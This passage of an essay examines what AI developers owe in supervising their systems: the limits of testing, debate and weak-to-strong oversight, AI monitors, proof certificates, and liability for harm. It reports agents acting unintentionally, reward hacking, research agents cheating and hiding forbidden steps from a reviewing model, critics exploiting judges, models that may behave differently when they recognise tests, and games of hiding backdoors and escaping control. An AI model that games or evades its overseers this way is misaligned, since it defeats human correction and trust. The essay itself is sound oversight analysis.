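*D* could stand for building a system, using it inside the company, or releasing it, so the derivation does not establish which of these acts is wrong. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* quotes OpenAI's sentence about deployment, then proposes a law against pursuing superintelligence at all. Extending the argument from deployment to development requires a further premise, either that building such a system is itself dangerous or that developers will deploy whatever they build.

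There is now some evidence that AI systems can be dangerous before they are released. The OpenAI system that reached the internet was still in training, so a rule about release would not have covered it. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had left to work for hours or days, and that took consequential actions their operators had not intended. If supervision is required because an unsupervised system may harm people, the requirement should apply as soon as the system can affect anyone outside the organization developing it.

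Restricting a model's release does little to limit its use inside the company that built it. Anthropic held back the full release of a model that it considered too dangerous for the public, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). Google said that it would give only vetted security experts access to its Gemini model, to keep it from hackers, as LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reported. Such limits make sense against misuse by outsiders, but they help much less when nobody can supervise the model, because the developer's own staff may still be giving it access to the company's code and computers.

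A ban on building would close that gap, and some people want one. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, has called for a moratorium on further training of AI models, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a more moderate position in *An Alien Mind*, arguing that developers should scale up their systems only as far as their confidence in safety allows. He also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. OpenAI has partly acted on his position. In September 2026 it paused training for the second time in three months, and Condon reports that it expected to need more pauses.

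Pachocki also gives an argument against a complete halt. OpenAI's progress on alignment and monitoring, he writes, has been closely tied to progress in AI generally. Its method of reading a model's reasoning, for instance, became possible only once models reasoned in words. If he is right, a ban on building models could delay the supervision methods that would allow it to end. He has an interest in saying so, but the example is a good one. The argument is much stronger against a ban on all training than against a ban on using unsupervised models for ordinary work.

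### Medicines that nobody fully understands

Doctors prescribe many medicines without knowing how they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and pharmacologists discovered its main mechanism only in 1971. Psychiatrists have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for decades and still do not know exactly why it helps. Regulators approve a medicine when trials show that it does patients more good than harm. Employers cannot read their employees' minds, so they judge them by their work. If good results are enough for medicines and employees, it seems unfair to demand more of an AI system.

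In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend a similar position. They distinguish the reasons that produced a decision, which explain it, from the reasons that count in its favour, which justify it. They argue that people can trust a model that is justifiable even if nobody can explain it. By that standard, a hospital could rely on the tumour-finding tool in Htin's example if biopsies kept confirming its results.

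This is a decisive objection to the rule that nobody may deploy what they cannot look inside. It is a weaker objection to a rule requiring supervision, because medicines are supervised. Trials provide evidence that does not depend on the manufacturer's word, and after approval doctors watch for side effects and regulators collect reports of them. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Researchers could discover this without looking inside the drug, but they had to monitor the patients taking it.

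Results are good evidence when harm shows up quickly, tests resemble real use, and a single failure is bearable. They are much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. If an agent causes a catastrophe at a rate of *p* per task, the chance that it completes *n* test tasks without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the test can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence but not lower ones. After 10,000 tasks without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a company that ran 100,000 tasks a day would have about 30 catastrophes a day.

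To show that catastrophes occur in fewer than one in a million tasks, the testers would need about three million tasks without one. No drug trial could enrol three million patients, but an AI company can run three million tests, so for many faults it could have better evidence than a drug regulator gets. Yet at a rate of one in a million, the company would still have a catastrophe about every ten days. That might be tolerable if the catastrophe is a deleted database with a backup, but it would be intolerable if it is a power cut across a whole region. Ruling out the power cut could take far more tests than anyone could run.

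More testing does not help if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Drug trials do not have this problem, because a pill cannot detect whether the patient is in a trial. An AI system that recognises tests might pass all three million of them and then behave badly in use, because the calculation limits only the rate of failure under test. Pachocki therefore wants future systems to hold human values whether or not they believe that people are supervising them, but good behaviour in tests they can recognise cannot show that they do.

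Employees can also behave well until their probation ends. Employers can manage this risk partly because they have much in common with the people they hire. A manager can ask an employee whether they see why a task matters, and can correct a misunderstanding by talking it over. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no professional upbringing, and that a conversation may not change how it is disposed to act. An employee also has a job to lose and can make only so many mistakes in a day, whereas thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once.

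The medicines analogy is more useful as a guide to how to deploy. A new drug usually goes first to a few dozen volunteers under close observation, then to hundreds of patients, then to thousands, and researchers stop if it does serious harm. A developer can start with a few users and reversible actions, and give the system more freedom as its record improves. The developer can supervise each stage, so it complies with O(*D* → *S*) throughout. This method does not catch harms that appear only at full scale, or a system that behaves well until its restrictions are lifted. If a developer has good reason to fear either, and no other way to guard against it, the developer should not take the next step.

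## The view that developers must build the means to supervise

The third view holds that a developer that cannot yet supervise its systems has a duty to become able to. It treats developers like a medical student who intends to practise surgery. She has no duty to remove an appendix before she is able to, but she has to learn how, and she must not operate alone until she has.

### A duty to acquire an ability

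This duty is compatible with the principle that ought implies can. The company with 5,000 changes a day cannot read them all today, but it can hire reviewers, build tools and pay for research that may let it check far more next year. Some political philosophers call this kind of obligation a *dynamic duty*, because it requires people to change what they will be able to do. It applies to limits that effort can change, such as a shortage of money, staff or knowledge, but not to limits set by a mathematical theorem.

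The law has long treated lack of skill (*imperitia* in Roman law) as a fault in itself. In *The Nature of the Mule* (2022), du Plessis examines how Roman lawyers came to this view. A surgeon who killed a slave by operating unskilfully was liable even if he had done his best, because he had taken on work he did not know how to do.

The duty to supervise falls only on developers that deploy, just as the duty to train in surgery falls only on people who intend to operate. A strict version of the third view requires a developer to build the means of supervision before deploying. A lenient version lets it deploy as long as it is working on those means.

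The lenient version is hard to defend as it stands. A student surgeon's diligence does not entitle her to operate alone, because her current patient gains nothing from the competence she will have in three years. Hospitals do let trainees operate, but on suitable cases and with a senior surgeon at hand. A developer can likewise limit its agents to work that is easy to undo, but if nobody can check the system, the developer has no equivalent of the senior surgeon. Early deployment is then acceptable because of the limits on the work, and a research programme cannot replace them.

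The duty to build the means to supervise a system still adds something to the duty not to deploy it. A developer could meet the duty not to deploy by permanently shelving its best system and closing its research team. If that system could have helped find new medicines, patients might fairly ask why nobody tried to make it safe to use.

### Spending, staff and pace

It is difficult to say how much developers must build. A good test is whether their checking keeps pace with what their systems produce. A fixed share of spending or staff is easy to state but is a worse test, because a company could spend a fifth of its research budget on methods that do not work.

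Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, offers a simple model of this. If agents make *r* changes a day and people can review *c*, then when *r* exceeds *c*, people review only *c*/*r* of the changes. For the company in the example, that share falls from 4% to 2% if its agents double their output. Beyond *c*, each additional change adds as much risk as it would if nobody were reviewing. Gholinejad applies the model to changes that agents base on outdated information about a project, but the arithmetic is the same for other faults.

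Hiring more reviewers to keep the share constant would not be enough either. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the serious faults in the changes they read. When the agents submitted 200 changes a day, and one in 1,000 had a serious fault, about one fault got through every 50 days. To keep to that rate with 5,000 changes a day, the company would have to catch 99.6% of the faults, because 25 times as many changes means the share it misses must be 25 times smaller.

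A company that cannot build the means to supervise its agents can still limit their output to what people can review, though Gholinejad acknowledges that it then gives up what the agents could have added. Research on supervision may fail through no fault of the researchers, so developers can only have a duty to try to build those means. They can meet the duty to keep output within what people can check whatever the research finds.

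This standard may be too strict for harmless software, where 25 times as much output could be worth a few more faults. It is more reasonable where the faults harm people who get little of the benefit, such as customers whose records leak.

### Smaller questions and outside critics

Developers can extend supervision by breaking a task into parts that people can check. Suppose one of the 5,000 changes adds a page for resetting forgotten passwords. A reviewer with ten minutes cannot tell whether the whole change is safe, but she may be able to tell whether the reset link expires, whether a stranger could guess it, and whether the page reveals who has an account.

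*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes *iterated amplification*, in which developers combine answers to easier subquestions and use the result to train a model on the harder question. The trained model can then help with even harder questions. The weakness is that someone must choose the subquestions, which may miss a fault in how the parts of a system work together. For example, a link may expire correctly on one server but still work on another whose clock is a day slow.

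Another approach is to have a second model criticise the work. For example, the second model might report that an expired link still works for anyone who is already logged in. The reviewer can test that claim in a minute, even if finding the problem herself might have taken a day. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier research in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also reported problems that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

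Elasky and colleagues tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the stronger model argued for its answer unopposed. Adding a critic raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. Judges in those three pairings also accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 points. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

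The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of taking the critic's word for them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the company could test both conditions with little effort before relying on an AI critic.

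### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, who may be a person. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a code change. One model writes the change, and the other claims that a certain function gives a wrong result. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a shared software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs.

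The experiments of 2023 and 2024 gave mixed results. Elasky and colleagues recount that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. The advantage shrank when the judge could read it too, and a 2024 study of mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains. Some of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters supplying evidence rather than from judges assessing it better. A reviewer who can read the code herself is in the same position as the judges for whom debate had a smaller advantage.

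In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, one defending each statement, and judges chose between the statements before and after reading the arguments. The experiments with people had 507 participants in total, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic.

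| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people and consultancy did not, so developers have good reason to give their reviewers an opposing argument. But a reviewer who is right 57.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, should not approve payment software alone. Results for AI judges varied by model, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 may have been due to chance.

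Developers can also use debate in training. A model trained to get high scores from another model may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results. When the judge worked without a critic, the scores it gave kept rising while the trained model's accuracy fell.

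They then added a critic and rewarded it for lowering the judge's confidence in the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on the correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

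The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. The researchers think players will probably exploit the judge in some such way unless developers restrict them. In this experiment they could use an answer key to detect the exploitation, but developers most need debate for work that has no answer key.

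Models can also try to settle their disagreement together, step by step. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. A developer therefore has to test a method on the judges who will use it.

### Arguments too complicated to refute

Debate has a deeper weakness, known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a faulty change by dividing "this change is safe" into 1,000 smaller claims, at least one of which is false and all of which are hard to check. The honest debater may know that one is false but be unable to say which, so the judge rules for the dishonest debater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

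*Prover-estimator debate* changes who has to find the error. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of those probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that smaller claim, and the process repeats until a person can settle the question. If neither model can find a mistake in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

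In a simplified version, the estimator gives each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, which is too low to approve the change. A dishonest prover that does not know where the flaw is cannot show that any particular figure is wrong, but an honest prover that can demonstrate its claims can successfully challenge a low figure.

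This protection also leads the method to reject some true arguments. If the correct figure for each claim were 99.99%, the whole argument would be about 90% likely to hold, but hardly anyone could tell 99.99% from 99.9%. The method therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not greatly change the conclusion. For the company, some sound changes would have to wait until an agent had rewritten them or added better tests, which seems reasonable for code that handles payments.

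Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average using about as much computation as its opponent. They corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. Their result counters the objection that debate must fail against obfuscation, but it does not show whether ordinary training would produce such an estimator.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor. They hope the model will outperform the supervisor by learning what the supervisor meant without copying the supervisor's mistakes. The company's reviewers could label their 200 changes a day as safe or unsafe, train a strong model on those labels, and use it to screen the other 4,800.

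Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

PGR = (strong model's score after weak training − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's best possible score − weak supervisor's score)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model could reach 80%, and training by the weak supervisor brings it to 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75, because the strong model gained 15 of a possible 20 points. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 finding that a model at the level of GPT-4, supervised only by a model at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the gap.

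Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI improve the method. Two researchers spent seven days on existing techniques and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. On subjects the copies had not worked on, their best technique scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the technique on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

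The agents also cheated. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but they had chosen a problem with a single objective score.

The project cost about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked. A later paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), puts the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the study's paid human researchers. At those prices, a large developer can hardly claim it cannot afford to look for better means of supervision, though having people judge what the agents find will cost more.

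Collecting more labels from weak teachers does not correct the mistakes they make consistently. A strong model can learn to ignore reviewers' random mistakes, but if they always miss the same kind of password leak, their labels teach it that the leak is safe. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows mathematically that the strong model improves at first, then levels off at a limit that depends on its supervisor's bias. The company would have to find out what its reviewers consistently miss, for example by having specialists examine a few changes in depth.

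### When the system pulls further ahead

Even a method that works today may fail with a stronger system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how models performed against one another in four games, each with a supervisor and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated the models' general ability in Elo points, the chess rating system in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They then used the results to estimate how often supervision would succeed across a 400-point gap.

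| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot deliberately hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is weak, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The estimates are generally lower for larger gaps.

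These are already the best results that Engels and colleagues could get by supervising in stages, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if each has a 90% chance, a chain of seven has only a 48% chance.

In the code game, stronger models wrote more working backdoors but were no better at hiding them. The games are also much simpler than real work, and the researchers told the models to deceive, so the percentages are poor forecasts for any real company. The direction of the results matters more for the duty to build, because it implies that each time a developer makes its systems more capable, it has to show again that its supervisors can supervise them, or keep the new system close enough in ability to one it already has good reason to trust.

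### Checking a certificate instead of the work

Some work comes with a certificate, which is evidence of correctness that is easy to check however capable its maker was. It takes effort to discover that 8,051 is not prime, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If an AI system supplies certificates like this, it matters much less that the system is more capable than its supervisors.

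Mathematical proofs that a computer can check are the best example. In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settled the *invariant subspace problem*. An operator is a rule for transforming the points of a space, here one with infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every operator of a certain standard kind maps some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator for which no such part exists.

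In 2013 two mathematicians announced a proof of the opposite answer to the invariant subspace problem, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it. Claude's paper is only five pages long, but it also has a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), the Lean version has no gaps and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, and two external checking programs accepted the main theorems.

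Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted. No machine checks this, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras points out. Anthropic lists the differences between the Lean version and the paper in a separate document. For instance, the Lean proof builds the operator using a different kind of limit. Reading a few definitions is far less work than checking the whole proof, but it takes an expert.

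Such checks can establish that something is true before anyone understands why. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean. Internazionale's *L'ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed the proof a day later, although the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said nobody yet knew why the theorem was true. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), his colleague Alex Kontorovich said the computer was far pickier than he was. This is encouraging for supervision, because people can verify work they could never have followed.

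The checker itself can have faults. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed how to make Lean display an absurd "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that a function that extracts part of a text gave one result in Lean's logic and another when it ran as compiled code. This contradiction could be used to prove any statement. The flaw was outside Lean's *kernel*, the core program that checks proofs, and the false proof relied on an extra axiom that anyone who looked at the list of assumptions would have seen. Lean's developers fixed the contradiction within five days. Following their guidance on checking proofs from outside and using independent checkers protect against such tricks.

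The company could ask its agents for certificates too. For the password page, an agent could submit a proof that nobody can reset a password without a valid, unexpired link. A reviewer would read the statement being proved, and a computer would check the proof. This is realistic for some software. Programmers have used proof tools to verify compilers, operating systems and cryptographic libraries, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. The work is slow even for experts, but AI systems have become good at it.

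Some requirements cannot be stated as theorems. A proof about reset links does not show that the page is easy to use or that the company should have built it. Gholinejad adds that many of a project's requirements appear neither in its code nor in its tests, such as the reason for a limit that a former employee chose. Certificates will therefore cover only part of the 5,000 changes. But where a wrong result would be disastrous and people can state precisely what must never happen, a developer needs a good reason to rely on an AI judge's opinion instead of asking for a proof.

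### Handing supervision to AI

Critics, debaters and trained screeners all let AI do some of the supervising. The company might go further and have AI monitors check all 5,000 changes. Whether that would fulfill its duty depends partly on how independent the monitors are.

Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss one serious fault in 1,000. With five such faults a day, one gets past them about every 200 days. If they all miss the same faults, the second and third monitors add nothing, and one gets past them about every two days.

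Adding more AI judges to a panel can do little to improve its accuracy. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues also found that larger panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate. When panel members were copies of one model, outnumbered members gave up a right answer more often than they replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

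Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 do the research and another copy of it approve each method's code before it ran. They found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, a figure that excludes any cheating they didn't detect. In some of these runs, an agent concealed a forbidden step to get its method through the review. They limited the project to problems that benchmarks can measure, and they cite a warning that automated researchers may be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgment lets errors pass.

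A second problem is who checks the monitor. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that AI agents used to monitor other agents are exposed to the same risks, and that detecting a problem does not prevent it. Adding another monitor to check the first raises the same question about the new one, so the chain has to end with something that people can check for themselves.

In mathematics, checking can end with a small proof-checking program and a theorem that an expert has read. For ordinary code, the company's reviewers could spend some of their time testing the monitor, for example by planting 300 faults of kinds they already understand. If the monitor catches all of them, the reviewers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of such faults. This evidence is independent, but it covers only familiar kinds of fault and holds only if the monitor does not recognise the test.

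Even if a reliable monitor did the work of supervision, the developer would still be responsible for it. Parents who hire a babysitter still have to choose someone competent, tell her about the child's allergy, and be reachable. English law has a similar idea, a *non-delegable duty*. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could be liable for a contractor's negligence during a school swimming lesson, even if the authority had taken care in choosing the contractor.

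A babysitter takes on a duty that the parents can hold her to, but a customer whose data leaks cannot demand compensation from an AI monitor. A developer who appoints one therefore still bears the whole duty. Gholinejad similarly argues that an agent may predict the results of a decision better than any engineer, but that the decision still belongs to the people who must answer for its costs and risks.

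The company may therefore let AI monitors read all 5,000 changes, and probably should, since otherwise nobody will read most of them. Its own people must still decide which faults are intolerable, test whether the monitors find them, and have the power to stop the agents when the monitors miss them. If the monitors miss too much in these tests, the company must improve them or release less.

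## The view that developers answer for harm whether or not they could have prevented it

However well a developer monitors its agents, some serious faults will get through, and somebody may be hurt. The fourth view is that the developer answers for the harm its systems do, whether or not it could have prevented that harm. Similarly, a guest who knocks over a vase usually explains what happened and offers to pay, even if she was being careful.

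### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control and predict it well enough. The maker of an ordinary lift can do both. But a machine that learns from experience follows rules that nobody wrote, and its makers cannot know in advance what it will do. If nobody was in control, blaming anyone for the harm it does seems unfair. Matthias called this problem a *responsibility gap*.

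Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Neither its programmers nor the commander who sent it chose the target, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

Some critics think the gap doesn't exist. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that holding people responsible includes demanding explanations and correcting what went wrong, and that both are still possible when a machine learns. People also control a system's design, testing and release, even if they don't control its later behaviour. The company that released 4,800 unread changes chose to release them. But that choice makes the company blameworthy only if it was wrong, so there may still be nobody to blame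 if the risk was worth taking.

Others think people can fill the gap by accepting responsibility. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a commander could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon did. Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that people who build autonomous systems are "morally entangled" with what those systems do, and should take responsibility for it much as parents do when their child breaks a window. Agreement can create a duty to explain or to pay, as when someone guarantees a friend's loan, but it cannot make someone guilty, because a volunteer who goes to prison for another person's crime is still innocent.

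Peter Königs questioned in 2022 whether the responsibility gap matters. People already live with harms that are nobody's fault, such as lightning strikes, and insurance can compensate the victims. The comparison is weaker for a commercial AI system, because a company chose to release it and profits from it. Someone whose house burned down because of the software can reasonably expect more from that company than they could expect from anyone after a lightning strike.

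These replies leave some harms for which no one is to blame. That may not matter much, but whether anyone is answerable or liable for those harms is a separate question.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that some systems leave part of the responsibility for an outcome with nobody. They model people and AI agents who influence one another, and give each participant *i* a share of responsibility *rᵢ* for each type of outcome. They require four things of any legitimate way of assigning the shares:

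- **Attributability:** only participants who causally affected the outcome have a share.
- **Foreseeability:** *rᵢ* is no larger than *fᵢ*, the probability of the outcome given the participant's action and what they knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches some minimum size.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions: how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. They argue that when *n* participants, including at least one person and one AI agent, keep reacting to one another in a loop, there are some outcomes for which no participant's foresight exceeds 1 − *a*, where *a* is the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. The shares can then add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). When *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, that total is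 less than 1, so no assignment meets all four requirements.

Suppose a reviewer and two coding agents keep revising one another's work. With three participants, some responsibility belongs to nobody if *a* is above 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. If each agent acts outside approval 87.5% of the time and its beliefs are 80% independent, *a* is 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7. Each participant can then have at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Their shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least 10% belongs to nobody.

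Few real systems are known to meet these conditions. None of the paper's three main examples does. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, both below 0.667, and a system that drafts policy for officials has no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga had to raise the trading agents' autonomy to 0.700 to produce a shortfall. They tested 3,000 randomly generated systems to check that the model behaves as the mathematics predicts, but they have not measured autonomy in a working deployment. The theorem also requires the loop to settle into a stable state. Oddly, at the company with 5,000 changes, those that reviewers send back to an agent may form a loop, but the 4,800 that nobody reads do not, unless the agents also react to people in some other way.

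The theorem is even less help in judging a developer outside the loop, whose responsibility is in dispute, because the model assumes that developer has none. It treats each agent's way of acting as fixed, so training the agent does not count as contributing to the outcome. By definition, nobody outside the loop affects the outcomes in question, so a developer that built the agents and sold them to someone else has no responsibility for those outcomes.

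The limit on foresight is doubtful too. Someone who knows that an outcome happens 95% of the time can predict it with 95% confidence, however independent the agents are. The foreseeability requirement also fails in cases without AI. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. Nearly everyone would say that he is fully responsible for the death. Under the requirement, he can have at most a sixth of the responsibility, because the chance of killing the stranger was one in six, and the rest belongs to nobody.

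Completeness is questionable because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount to divide up. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each may be responsible for the whole loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that courts sometimes hold each defendant liable for all of an indivisible harm, and they suggest assigning responsibility to groups. Their theorem is best read as an argument against limiting responsibility to what each person could foresee.

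### Answering without being at fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener rejects that limit. He defends *strict moral answerability*, which means owing an account of a harm whether or not one is at fault for it. The word "strict" comes from strict liability in law, which likewise does not depend on fault.

Baum, Kiener and their colleagues apply the idea to AI agents. Suppose the professor whose agent handles her correspondence has instructed it well and checked its work carefully, but it still exposes a colleague's confidential draft through an interaction unlike any she has seen. Although she did nothing wrong, they hold that she owes her colleague an answer.

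David Shoemaker's account of answerability implies that the professor is not answerable for the leak. He argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did. If nobody could have foreseen the leak, the professor had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity is enough, and that she had one. She knew that an agent with access to her mail might leak something, and she could have taken precautions against leaks in general. Taking precautions is itself a way of responding to the reasons against a harm.

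The professor has to answer for harm from using the agent only if it is the kind of harm her role requires her to guard against. If a student trips on the stairs while reading one of the agent's emails, the professor does not have to answer for the fall. If the agent leaks the draft because its design makes it ignore good instructions, Baum and colleagues hold the provider answerable. The professor and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm.

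This view is compatible with the principle that ought implies can. If the developer could not have prevented the leak, it had no duty to do so. Its duty to answer begins after the harm, and it can fulfil that duty by explaining what the system was for, how it tested the system, and why it thought the release acceptable. It can do this even if nobody can explain why the model acted as it did. A developer is answerable only if it could have taken precautions, but any developer that chose to release a system could at least have held it back.

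A duty to pay can exist without fault. In *Vincent v Lake Erie* (1910), a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. Minnesota's Supreme Court accepted that staying was prudent, but it made the shipowner pay because he had saved his ship at the dock owner's expense. A company that releases changes that nobody has read, because their benefits outweigh their risks, is in a similar position. Even if the release was justified, it is fair to ask the company to pay the people it harmed.

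### Strict liability and the malfunction doctrine

Courts have long imposed strict liability for some dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords made a mill owner pay when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, though he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants to extend strict liability to advanced AI. He argues that under negligence law, a developer is liable only if it failed to take a precaution it should have taken. If harm comes from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", there is no such precaution, and the victim gets no compensation.

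Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that releasing the system can itself be negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He argues that a developer that released a dangerous model and then said it could not reduce the danger would risk punitive damages. He found no case over a model's dangerous misaligned behaviour in which the developer argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions. California also bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

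This is a good reply when a model is too dangerous to release. It helps less when the release was reasonable and someone was hurt anyway, the case in which negligence and strict liability give different results.

American courts may be reluctant to class AI development as abnormally dangerous. They have generally refused to apply that classification to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Under the current *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, an activity in common use cannot qualify. Ramakrishnan points out that this exception will matter more as powerful models spread.

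He proposes a *behavioural malfunction doctrine* instead. Normally an injured person must produce evidence that the developer was careless, which may require expert witnesses. Many qualified experts have worked for AI companies, still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. Under his proposal, evidence of a clear malfunction would be enough to put the case before a jury. A model might count as malfunctioning if it did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, or if it violated a clear expectation of safety.

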